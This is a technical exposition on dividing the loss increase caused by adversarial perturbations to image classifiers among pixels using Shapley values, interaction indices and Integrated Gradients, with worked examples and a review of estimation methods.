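Two gradients are unlikely to be enough for a real network over a long distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed Integrated Gradients exactly for three CIFAR-10 networks, starting from a black image. Even after they excluded the hardest images, the trapezoidal rule needed about 90 to 220 gradients on average to get within 5% of the exact values. The path from a clean image to an attacked one is far shorter, so fewer gradients may be enough there.

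### An example with three pixels

Take an attack that changes three pixels, and measure each change in multiples of the limit ε, so that δ = (1, 1, 1). The gradient at the clean image is g = (2, 1, 0). The Hessian has H₁₃ = H₃₁ = 2 and H₂₃ = H₃₂ = −1, and all its other entries are zero. For any changes to the three pixels, the loss increase is

$$2\delta_1 + \delta_2 + 2\delta_1\delta_3 - \delta_2\delta_3.$$

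The full attack raises the loss by 4, and no other perturbation within the limit raises it more. Since Hδ = (2, −1, 1), the formula gives the shares 2 + 1 = 3, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

| Measure | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss increase when added alone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss decrease when removed last | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
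| Shapley value | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The loss in this example has no curvature along any single pixel, so the second row is also gradient times perturbation at the clean image, and the third row is the same product at the attacked image. The joint effects are +2 for pixels 1 and 3 and −1 for pixels 2 and 3, a net gain of 1. Adding the pixels separately leaves out this gain and removing them separately counts it twice, so only the Shapley values add up to the actual increase of 4.

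Pixel 3 has a Shapley value of 0.5 even though its gradient at the clean image is zero. Changing it alone has no effect on the loss. Changing it adds 2 to the loss if only pixel 1 has already changed, subtracts 1 if only pixel 2 has, and adds 1 if both have. A fast gradient sign attack would leave pixel 3 unchanged because it uses the gradient at the clean image. PGD would change it on the second step, after the changes to pixels 1 and 2 had made its gradient positive.

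Deng and colleagues class the removal of a single feature among the methods that ignore interactions. This seems to contradict the table because they expand the model around a different point, the input from which they remove the feature. The change from that input involves only that feature. When the model is expanded around the clean image instead, removing pixel 1 from the attack lowers the loss by the pixel's own effect of 2 plus its whole joint effect of 2 with pixel 3. A removal score therefore does depend on interactions, but it counts each joint effect in full for every pixel involved.

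### Signs and sizes

A positive share means that adding the unit raises the loss on average over all orders, though not necessarily in every order, as pixel 3 shows.

A pixel's share can be zero because the classifier ignores the pixel or because the pixel's effects cancel. If H₁₃ were 1 instead of 2, pixel 3 would add 1 when only pixel 1 is present, subtract 1 when only pixel 2 is present, and have no effect in the other two cases. Its share would be zero even though it takes part in two joint effects, so the shares alone cannot distinguish it from a pixel the classifier ignores.

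A negative share means that the unit lowers the loss on average. It is tempting to conclude that the attacker made a mistake and that the attack would be stronger without this unit. With PGD that may be true, because the search can stop short of the best perturbation. But even a perfect attack can contain negative shares. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 5 and −3 and a joint effect of 4, and the attack changes each by +1:

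- The first pixel alone raises the loss by 5.
- The second pixel alone lowers it by 3.
- Together they raise it by 6, which is the maximum within the limit.

The two pixels' Shapley values are 7 and −1. Restoring the second pixel to its original value would still weaken the attack, reducing the loss increase from 6 to 5. The second pixel's share is negative because it averages two effects: perturbing that pixel first lowers the loss by 3, while perturbing it after the other pixel raises the loss by only 1.

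When the loss is quadratic and the perturbation maximizes it under an L-infinity limit, a pixel's share can be negative only if the slope at the clean image opposes the pixel's change δᵢ more strongly than the slope at the perturbed image supports it. The slope at the perturbed image is either zero or in the direction the pixel moved, since otherwise the attacker could raise the loss further. Its product with δᵢ is therefore never negative.

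Under an L-infinity limit, the size of δᵢ is a poor guide to the unit's share, because attacks such as the fast gradient sign method move nearly all pixels by the same ε. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. The best attack on this model adds or subtracts ε at every pixel, depending on the sign of that pixel's weight. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A map of |δ| would be uniform grey, but pixel i's share in the margin game is ε|wᵢ|, so a map of the shares would show which parts of the digit the model relies on.

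A perturbation's size is more informative under an L2 limit, because the attacker has a fixed total to distribute and must put more of it where it raises the loss most. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, and each share is proportional to δᵢ². If the loss is curved, the relation is looser. In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in the game that divides the size of the required perturbation among image regions. The regions' shares looked similar to the perturbation's size in each region for L2 attacks, but usually not for L-infinity attacks.

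### Restoring a pixel and attacking without it

Pixels 2 and 3 have the same share in the example, but restoring pixel 2 to its clean value leaves the loss increase at 4, while restoring pixel 3 lowers it to 3. Restoring pixel 1, whose share is 3, lowers the increase to zero. The effect of restoring a single pixel is in the row for removals, not in the Shapley values.

The shares also don't show which pixels the attack needs to succeed. Suppose the prediction flips once the loss has risen by 3.5. Only pixels 1 and 3 together, or all three, reach that level, so pixels 1 and 3 are necessary and pixel 2 is not. If a rise of 2.5 is enough, pixels 1 and 2 also succeed as a pair, and pixel 3 is no longer necessary. The shares are 3, 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases because the loss game has no threshold. Someone who wants to know which pixels are critical for the flip could define another game, in which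 v(S) is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. Its shares would divide credit for the flip instead of the loss increase.

A defender might instead want to know how much weaker the attack would be if nobody could change pixel 1. Restoring pixel 1 while keeping the other changes brings the loss increase to zero. But an attacker who knew about the restriction would lower pixel 3 instead of raising it. The perturbation (0, 1, −1) raises the loss by 2, which is half the original increase. The equally damaging perturbations of Mądry and colleagues were very different from one another, so real attackers may have many such alternatives, and protecting a pixel with a high share may achieve little.

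*Exploiting the Sensitivity of $L_2$ Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (2020) proposes erasing random pixels of an image and filling the gaps from their surroundings, because this is likely to corrupt some of the pixels an L2 attack depends on. Since the method removes many changes at once, defeating an attack this way doesn't show how much any one pixel contributed. The filled-in values are also estimates, not the true clean values, so the resulting images are not coalitions of the perturbation game.

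### Comparison with the adversarial saliency map

Researchers were ranking pixels for attacks well before they used the Shapley value. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) wanted to change as few pixels as possible. They compute the derivative of every class output F_k with respect to every pixel value and use these derivatives to build an adversarial saliency map. The map scores each pixel by how useful increasing it would be for getting the image classified as a chosen target class t.

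*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, explains the rule. A pixel scores zero if increasing it would lower the target output, or would raise the other outputs in total. Otherwise its score is the product of the two effects:

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{k \neq t}\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels, computes a new map and repeats. It made a network that classifies handwritten digits output the chosen class in 97.10% of cases, and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

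The map scores pixels for the next change, whereas the Shapley value divides the loss increase from a finished perturbation among its units. The map doesn't contain δ. In the three-pixel example, a map based on the clean slopes would give pixel 3 a score of zero. After a change to pixel 1, the slope at pixel 3 would be 2, and a new map could include that slope. Each run of the attack therefore adds pixels in a single order, while the Shapley value averages over all orders.

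Wang and colleagues' main objection to the saliency map, in the supplement to their 2021 paper, is that it is "biased to a specific context". This is a fair criticism of the map as an attribution, but not of the attack, because an attacker choosing the next pixel needs to know its effect on the current image, not its average effect over images they will never submit. The scores also don't add up to any set total, because each is a product of two slopes.

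*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) faults the saliency map for ignoring how pixel changes work together, and sorts perturbations into those that mainly suppress the true class, those that mainly promote the target class, and those that do both. Shapley values allow the same distinction while accounting for joint effects. If the game's score is the target logit minus the true logit, it combines the two effects, as the map does. Because Shapley values are linear in the score, each unit's share is exactly the sum of a part for each logit. For example, a share of 3 might consist of 1 from raising the target logit and 2 from lowering the true one.

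### The linear account of adversarial examples

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, many people suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They argued the opposite: networks are so close to linear that tiny changes to many pixels add up. In the game, the pure form of this account is the case H = 0. The shares are then

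$$\phi_i = \delta_i g_i,$$

and for the fast gradient sign method they equal ε|gᵢ|. None is negative. Adding a unit first, removing it last and averaging over all orders give the same number. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the average unit would be responsible for about 0.03% of the damage.

We can test the linear account on a finished attack by measuring how much the loss rises when each unit is added alone and how much it falls when only that unit is removed from the full perturbation. If the account is right, the sum of the rises and the sum of the falls should both equal the total loss increase. In the three-pixel example, the sums are 3 and 5, and the total is 4. For changes as small as 8/255 at a single pixel, the first sum is nearly the same as the prediction from the clean gradient, so comparing it with the total shows how much of the loss increase that gradient explains.

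The score has to be the difference between two fixed logits. If the score were the loss, even logistic regression would fail the test, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the logits.

The sums could agree even if the linear account were wrong, because joint effects can cancel. This happens for pixel 3 in the variant with H₁₃ = 1, where adding it first and removing it last both give zero. Scoring random coalitions as well would expose most such cases, because under the linear account a random half of the units should do about half of the damage. But no coalition can reveal whether the output rises in a straight line or along a curve as a single pixel changes, because the game switches each unit fully on or off. A model that adds up a different curved function of each pixel would therefore pass every test of this kind. To detect such curvature, one can halve the whole perturbation and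 check whether its effect also halves.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear account in another way. Their algorithm finds every point on a line where a piecewise linear network switches from one linear formula to another. The line between an image and its fast gradient sign version crossed many pieces, each with its own formula, whereas the two images would share one formula if the account were literally true. This line usually crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of normally trained networks.

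The researchers point out that many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the line. The average error was above 250%. They conclude that this falsifies the account's basic assumption.

The result is strong evidence against using δᵢgᵢ as a unit's share, because that share depends on the gradient at one pixel. It is weaker evidence against the linear account of the total damage, because errors at different pixels can cancel in the total. Along the attack in the three-pixel example, the gradient differs from its clean value by an average of 55% of its initial length, but the linear prediction of 3 underestimates the true increase of 4 by only a quarter. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's logits for one digit as they increased ε, and the lines were conspicuously straight in places. Such a plot shows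 the combined effect of all pixels, so the individual slopes could still change a lot. The Shapley game could test the two claims separately, since it measures both the total and each unit's share on the same perturbation.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input, so the more robust networks were also the more linear ones. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' account, because a linear function with small slopes is hard to attack. In the loss game with H = 0, the total damage from the fast gradient sign method is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so a network can be robust if that sum is small. But linearity alone cannot explain why some networks are more vulnerable than others.

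### Published evidence on individual units

Very little of this has been measured in published work. The clearest examples are in the supplement to the 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, which shows maps of pixel-level shares for a few images under L2 attacks. Beside them are maps from the group's other game, which concerns the size of perturbation an attack needs. Judged by eye, the two kinds of map mostly highlight the same areas, such as a dog's head and a horse's body, but they disagree for a potted plant. The group estimated the shares by dividing each pixel's change into small slices, which moves the values towards Integrated Gradients if the loss or margin is far from quadratic.

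The same paper's main figures colour whole groups of pixels by their average share, which hides differences within a group. The studies of transfer by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues concentrate on interactions averaged over all pairs of units. Measurements of how unequal the shares are, how many are negative, or how closely they follow δᵢgᵢ are hard to find. All three would help test the linear account, which predicts no negative shares for a one-step attack on a locally linear loss.

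## Estimating the values for real images

The three-pixel example needed eight evaluations of the loss. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if each one is a unit, there are 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ coalitions, a number with more than 45,000 digits.

Grouping pixels into regions reduces the computation, but exact values are still practical only for very coarse maps, and anything finer needs an estimate. On hardware that runs the classifier on 1,000 images a second, scoring every coalition takes about a minute for 16 regions, 17 minutes for 20 and 12 days for 30. Zhang and colleagues use 256 regions, which have about 10⁷⁷ coalitions.

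### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling averages each unit's marginal contributions over a random sample of the n! orders. Each order takes only n + 1 model runs, because the score after adding one unit is also the score before adding the next (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*).

The estimates are right on average. Their typical error is σ/√m, where m is the number of orders and σ is the standard deviation of a unit's contribution across orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. If σ is half of a region's share, 100 orders reduce the error to 5% of the share. With 256 regions, this takes 25,700 model runs, or less than half a minute at the speed above. With 150,528 units, 100 orders take over four hours for a single image, and σ may well be larger relative to each unit's tiny share.

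Guarantees that hold for every game are much weaker. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) proves one that uses only the number of players and the range of the score. For 256 regions, this bound requires about 473,000 orders, or 120 million model runs, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the Euclidean length of the vector of all 256 errors stays below a tenth of that range. Estimating σ from the sampled orders is more useful.

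Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that a single order and its reverse give the exact shares if units interact only in pairs. Unit i comes before unit j in one order and after it in the other, so each unit is credited with their joint effect once, and averaging gives each unit half. In the three-pixel example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the pixels contributions of 2, 1 and 1, and the reverse order gives them 4, 0 and 0. The averages, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, are the exact Shapley values. When the loss curve bends sharply, as it does near the decision boundary, larger groups also interact, and one pair of orders is not enough to give the exact shares.

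### Fitting a regression

The Shapley values are also the solution of a regression problem. They are the numbers φᵢ that minimize

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \Bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2$$

under the condition that they add up to v(N) − v(∅). In other words, they give the best additive approximation to the game when very small and very large coalitions get the most weight.

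With three units, all the weights are equal. In the three-pixel example, the coalitions {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} score 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and 0. The shares 3, 0.5 and 0.5 give predictions of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 1 for these scores. Of all sets of three numbers that sum to 4, these shares have the smallest total squared error.

KernelSHAP (Lundberg, 2017) draws a random sample of coalitions and solves the regression on that sample. Every model run helps estimate every unit's share, whereas a run in permutation sampling helps estimate only the shares of the units added just before and just after it. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that KernelSHAP's error also shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so any advantage is a constant factor. The regression has a unique solution only with at least n − 1 sufficiently different coalitions. For 150,528 pixel values, that means over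 150,000 model runs and a matrix of about 180 gigabytes, so regression is practical only when the units are regions.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) recommends scoring each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other units. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works so well. Any game is the sum of two games, with the scores

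$$\frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

In the game on the right, a coalition and its complement have the same score. The change in score when unit i joins a coalition S is therefore the negative of the change when i joins the other units outside S. The two changes have equal weight in the Shapley value, so they cancel, and all Shapley values in this game are zero. Pairing each coalition with its complement removes this game from the regression.

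### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

An additive function only roughly approximates a neural network. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, instead fit boosted decision trees to the sampled scores, because the Shapley values of trees can be computed quickly and exactly. They then use sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the network's scores and the trees' predictions, and add these to the trees' Shapley values, which works because Shapley values are linear. The error of this method, Regression MSR, was up to 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, an improved KernelSHAP that was previously the best method.

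Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, uses trees to find the strongest joint effects and then fits a regression that ignores the part with zero Shapley values. One of their tests used a vision transformer and images cut into 16 patches, with 1,705 model runs per image:

| Estimator | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.000120 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 |
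| Regression MSR | 0.000010 |

Permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so it would need about 12 times as many runs to match the best result here. OddSHAP did better than Regression MSR on most of the larger games. Another method, which assumes that groups of five or more units have no joint effect, did well on models made of decision trees, but its error on the image game was 0.00053, worse than permutation sampling's. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that deep networks have substantial joint effects in larger groups. But their players were whole image patches, and a perturbation of 8/255 may produce simpler effects.

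All of these methods fix their sampling scheme before any scores are computed. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each new coalition based on the scores so far, but a run with 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made this approach 233 to 1,634 times faster at about the same accuracy. Over 14 games and budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, it had the lowest average error at every budget, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP. Choosing the coalitions still takes time, so the method is worthwhile when one evaluation takes 0.1 seconds or more. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP was faster, and an image classifier that processes large batches often takes less than 0.01 seconds per image.

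It is uncertain how far these gains carry over to adversarial perturbations, because neither 2026 benchmark includes a game over one. The image games in both benchmarks have only 14 to 16 players, few enough to score every coalition. The larger games, with up to 111 players, use tabular data.

Another option is to train a second network to output all the Shapley values of an input in one pass, as FastSHAP does. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. For perturbations, this would require training the network on many attacked images, and probably retraining it for every new classifier. That could be worthwhile in a study of thousands of attacks on one model, but not for a few images.

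### Splitting each unit into sub-units

For single pixels, gradients are much more economical, since one backward pass through a network gives the slope at every pixel. In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues use them in a scheme with three steps:

1. Split each δᵢ into K equal sub-units of size δᵢ/K, which makes a game with nK players. The sub-units of one pixel are interchangeable, so they have equal shares, and the pixel's share is K times the share of one of them.
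2. Replace a sub-unit's marginal contribution to a coalition S with the first-order Taylor term, which is δᵢ/K times the slope at pixel i when only S is present.
3. Draw T random coalitions of each size from 0 to nK − 1 and average the results.

If f is the score as a function of the image, and S_st is the t-th coalition of size s, the estimate is

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{\delta_i}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{s=0}^{nK-1}\nabla_i f\bigl(x+\delta^{(S_{st})}\bigr)\right].$$

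Estimating the values for all pixels together takes on the order of nKT passes through the network. To keep n small, Wang and colleagues group the pixels into 4 × 4 blocks. This leaves 3,136 units in a 224 × 224 image, so K = 10 and T = 1 would take 31,360 forward and backward passes. If every colour value were a unit, the same settings would take 1.5 million.

Because of a misprint, Equation 7 in the paper's main text multiplies each term by the binomial coefficient of nK − 1 and |S| instead of dividing by it. With three sub-units, code that followed the printed equation would give a coalition of one a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/6, and all the weights would add up to 2 instead of 1. The supplement by Wang and colleagues has the correct version, and the sampling formula matches it by giving every coalition size the same weight.

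The supplement also proves that the shares add up to the total change in the score, but the proof covers the sub-units' exact Shapley values, not the Taylor terms that replace them. The paper also treats the sum of the sub-units' shares as an approximation to the pixel's own Shapley value, although splitting players can change how a game's total is divided. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives a simple example in which players A and B achieve something only together, so each gets half. If A splits into two players and all three are necessary, each gets a third, so A's two parts together get two thirds. Wang and colleagues split every pixel into the same number of parts, which prevents this distortion but not a subtler one.

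### The limit for many sub-units

Wang and colleagues do not discuss what happens to the shares as K grows. The following derivation is not in their paper or its supplement, but it needs only their scheme and a formula by Guillermo Owen that Mitchell and colleagues restate:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S_q \cup \{i\}) - v(S_q)\bigr]\,dq$$

Here S_q is a random coalition that includes each of the other players independently with probability q.

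Apply this to the sub-units. If K is large, a random coalition S_q contains close to a fraction q of each pixel's sub-units, so the partly attacked image is close to x + qδ. Its typical distance from that point is at most ‖δ‖/(2√K), which for K = 100 is 5% of the perturbation's length. One more sub-unit of pixel i therefore adds about δᵢ/K times the slope at x + qδ. Multiplying by the K sub-units of the pixel gives the limit

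$$\phi_i \to \delta_i\int_0^1 \nabla_i f(x+q\delta)\,dq.$$

This is the formula for Integrated Gradients with the clean image as the baseline. As Sarpong and Commey note, it is also the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to a continuum of players.

The limit is an established result. Sundararajan and Najmi reach it by slicing each feature's change, and Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, prove it for the joint effect of any group of features. Stiller and colleagues use a related limit, in which they refine a grid over space instead of the steps within each feature.

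The limit divides the increase differently from the Shapley values, as a small example shows. Let f = a²b, and let the attack change (a, b) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Neither change alone affects f, but together they raise it by 1, so each has a Shapley value of ½. On the straight line a = b = q, the slopes with respect to a and b are 2ab = 2q² and a² = q². Their integrals from q = 0 to q = 1 are 2/3 and 1/3, in proportion to the powers of a and b.

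For this function and any K, the scheme's average shares with exact marginal contributions are 2/3 − 1/(6K) for a and 1/3 + 1/(6K) for b. The Taylor step lowers a's average share to 2/3 − 2/(3K). It leaves b's unchanged because f is linear in b.

| K | Exact contributions: a, b | Taylor terms: a, b | Sum of Taylor shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.000, 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.333, 0.417 | 0.750 |
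| 10 | 0.650, 0.350 | 0.600, 0.350 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 0.665, 0.335 | 0.660, 0.335 | 0.995 |
| Limit | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.667, 0.333 | 1.000 |

No value of K gives a and b ½ each. With K = 1, the game is the original one, but the Taylor step misses half of the total. The slope along a is zero whenever a or b is zero, so a gets nothing. With a large K, the shares add up to the right total, but they are those of the path integral.

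Averaging gradients at evenly spaced points on the line gives the same limit with far less computation. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) did this for a smooth function with 10,000 players and got an error of 0.4% with 5 points and 0.025% with 20. Image classifiers are less smooth and need more points, but even the numbers of points that Sotoudeh and Thakur found for much longer paths are far smaller than the 31,360 passes in the example above.

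### When the two divisions differ

Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split of joint effects a bias. Their synthetic test uses the same function as above with different letters and takes the path integral as the true answer, so it confirms the convergence but cannot show that the Shapley value is wrong. The Shapley value uses attacks that apply some changes in full and leave out the others, while the path integral uses attacks that apply all the changes at reduced strength. Both kinds of attack stay within the norm limit. The Shapley value fits better if the question is what the attack would do without some of its parts.

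The two divisions agree for a quadratic loss, so the choice between them matters little if the loss is nearly quadratic between the two images. Even in the earlier linear model, whose loss is far from quadratic, the choice changed each unit's share by less than 7%. But sharp bends in the loss can make the difference extreme. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, as a increases from 0 to 5 and b from 0 to 1. The path integral assigns the whole increase of 1 to b, because b is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither change alone increases the minimum. (Their paper mistakenly gives 2.5 and −1.5.) Networks with ReLU units contain many bends of this kind.

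In practice, the two approaches often rank features in the same order. Belahcen and Mussard compared them on 138 cases in which changes to a loan application turned a rejection into an approval, and the order differed in 17 (12.3%). They also turned a handwritten 1 into a 7 by changing 109 pixels, starting with those that had the highest shares. The classifier gave the 7 a probability of at least one half after 4 pixels when the shares came from finely split changes, after 5 when they came from ordinary Shapley values, and after 14 when the pixels with the largest changes came first. Either approach may therefore be adequate for finding the most important pixels, but this test used a single pair of images and much larger changes than a typical attack.

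The difference matters more when the exact size or sign of a share is important, or when comparing a group's share with its members' shares, which always add up to the group's share in the path integral. It matters most when the score is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The slope of this score is zero almost everywhere, so the path integral and the sub-unit scheme both give every pixel a share of zero, but permutation sampling still works.

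### Checking an estimate

The easiest check is to compare the sum of the shares with v(N) − v(∅), which takes two model runs to compute. For the sub-unit scheme, a large gap means that K is too small for the Taylor step or T is too small for the sampling. In the example with K = 1, the sum is 0.5 instead of 1.

The shares can be wrong even when their sum is correct. Permutation sampling gives the correct sum after a single order, because the contributions in any order add up to the total. For a²b, a single order gives one variable a share of 1 and the other 0, when both should be ½. KernelSHAP gives the correct sum because its regression is constrained to do so. A better check for these methods is to repeat the estimate with a new random sample and see how much the shares change.

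The sum also cannot distinguish the Shapley value from the path integral, because both divide the same total. Comparing their shares over 16 image regions shows how much the choice matters for a particular attack. The exact Shapley values for these regions can be computed from all 65,536 coalitions. The path integral's shares can be estimated by averaging the gradients along the straight line, multiplying by δ and adding up the results within each region. With enough points on the line, any remaining gap comes from the difference between the two rules, not from estimation error.

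## Interactions between units and groups of units

In the three-pixel example, pixels 2 and 3 have the same Shapley value for different reasons. The conflict between them cancels half of pixel 2's own effect, while pixel 3's entire share comes from its interactions with the other two pixels. To see such differences, one has to measure the joint effects themselves.

### The interaction index

Take two units i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither. Their surplus is what they add to S together minus what each adds to S separately:

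$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S_{ij}) - v(S_i) - v(S_j) + v(S)$$

Here Sᵢ is S with unit i added, Sⱼ is S with unit j added, and Sᵢⱼ is S with both.

The interaction index is a weighted average of this surplus over all such coalitions:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Every coalition size from 0 to n − 2 gets the same total weight, as in the Shapley value. A positive index means that the two units reinforce each other on average, and a negative one means that they interfere with each other or have overlapping effects.

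In their 2020 paper on transfer, Wang and colleagues describe the index in two other ways and prove that both give this formula. First, it is unit i's Shapley value when j is always present, minus its value when j is always absent. Second, it is the Shapley value of i and j merged into a single player, minus the value of each in a game without the other. For pixels 1 and 3, the merged player's value is 3.5. Pixel 1's value is 2 in the game without pixel 3, and pixel 3's value is −0.5 in the game without pixel 1, so the index is 3.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 2. The index is −1 for pixels 2 and 3, and 0 for pixels 1 and 2.

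### The index and the Hessian

These three numbers are also the products of the pixel changes with the Hessian entries, because the example's loss is quadratic. For small perturbations, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$I_{ab} = \delta_a H_{ab}\,\delta_b + \text{terms of third and higher order in } \delta.$$

The proof substitutes the second-order expansion of the loss into the surplus. The constant, the gradient terms and every Hessian term that doesn't involve both a and b cancel. The H_ab and H_ba terms remain, each with a factor of ½, and add up to δ_a H_ab δ_b. This sum doesn't depend on S, so averaging over S leaves it unchanged.

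Doubling a small perturbation therefore quadruples its interactions. So two attacks can be compared only if their perturbations are similar in size, as Wang and colleagues insist.

The approximation can fail badly in the loss game. In the linear model with a margin of −4, units A and B add 3 and 2 to the margin, and their index is 1.030. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is only 0.0177 at the clean image, so the Hessian formula gives 3 × 2 × 0.0177 = 0.106, about a tenth of the true value. ReLU networks cause a different problem. The function max(0, a + b − 1) is flat around a = b = 0, so its Hessian there is zero. Raising either variable alone from 0 to 1 has no effect, but raising both adds 1, so the index is 1. To measure Hessians, Wang and colleagues replaced ReLU with Softplus, which is smooth. The Hessian entries in three CIFAR-10 networks were far smaller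 than 1, but 3,072 pixel values form 4.7 million pairs, so tiny interactions can still add up to a large part of the loss increase.

### A shortcut for the mean

Computing all these indices would be hopeless, but their mean is easy to compute. Fix a unit i and add up its indices with every other unit j. Each index is the value of j with i always present minus its value with i always absent. By efficiency, the first set of values adds up to v(N) − v({i}), and the second to v(N ∖ {i}) − v(∅). Subtracting, averaging over i and dividing by the number of partners gives the formula of Wang and colleagues:

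$$\bar{I} = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in N}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the loss decrease from removing unit i from the full perturbation minus the loss increase from adding it alone. In the three-pixel example, the decreases are 4, 0 and 1, and the increases are 2, 1 and 0. The differences are therefore 2, −1 and 1. Their average is 2/3, and dividing it by n − 1 = 2 gives 1/3, which equals the mean of the three indices, 2, −1 and 0.

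For 256 regions, the formula gives the exact mean interaction over all 32,640 pairs from 514 model runs. But positive and negative interactions cancel in the mean. If the Hessian entry for pixels 1 and 3 were 1 instead of 2, the indices would be 1, −1 and 0, and their mean would be 0, as it is for a linear model.

The formula also ignores every coalition with more than one unit and fewer than n − 1. Suppose four interchangeable units score 1 for any single unit, 2 for any pair, 3 for any three and 4 for all of them. This game is additive, so the units don't interact. If every pair scores 10 instead of 2, the game is far from additive, but the mean stays at zero because no pair appears in the formula. Each individual index is also zero because the units are interchangeable. A mean near zero is therefore weak evidence that an attack's components act independently. A mean of exactly zero implies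 only that the units' effects have the same sum whether each unit is added alone to the clean image or removed alone from the full perturbation.

### Splitting the index by order

The missing information returns when the average is taken separately for each coalition size. The order of an interaction is the number m of other units present, and the order-m interaction of i and j is their average surplus over coalitions of exactly that size:

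$$I_{ij}^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[\Delta_{ij}(S)\bigr], \qquad I_{ij} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2} I_{ij}^{(m)}$$

In the four-unit game with strong pairs, the interactions of orders 0, 1 and 2 are 8, −16 and 8. Two units strengthen each other's effect when no other unit is present, but adding a third makes their interaction negative. The average over the three orders is 0, so it shows neither effect. For a quadratic loss, the interactions of all orders are equal, so differences between orders reveal joint effects among three or more units.

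Ren and colleagues, in their work on robustness, prove a relation that explains why a unit's contributions to coalitions of intermediate size cancel out of its mean interaction over all orders. When m increases by one, the average amount that unit i adds to coalitions of size m changes by exactly the mean order-m interaction between i and the other units. In the four-unit game, a unit adds 1, 9, −7 and 1 to coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the successive changes are 8, −16 and 8. Summing the changes over all orders leaves only the last contribution minus the first.

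When the players are perturbation units, the order of an interaction measures how much of the attack has already been applied. Low-order interactions describe the classifier near the clean image, and high-order interactions describe it near the finished adversarial example. The published measurements by order use different players, so they have a different meaning.

### Ren and colleagues' results on high orders

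Ren and colleagues use regions of the image in a 16 × 16 grid as players, not parts of the perturbation, and the score is the log-probability of the true class. They sampled 200 pairs of regions for each order, and 100 coalitions per pair, on both clean and attacked images. They used PGD attacks with a limit of 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and matched the attacks' strength so that an untargeted attack lowered the true-class logit by about 8.

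In a normally trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, interactions of orders below 0.5n fell only slightly under attack. At order 0.95n, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059. Other networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern, as did a network for 3D shapes. Setting absent regions to zero instead of average values did not change the pattern. Ren and colleagues conclude that attacks mainly affect high-order interactions, which they associate with complex, global features of the image.

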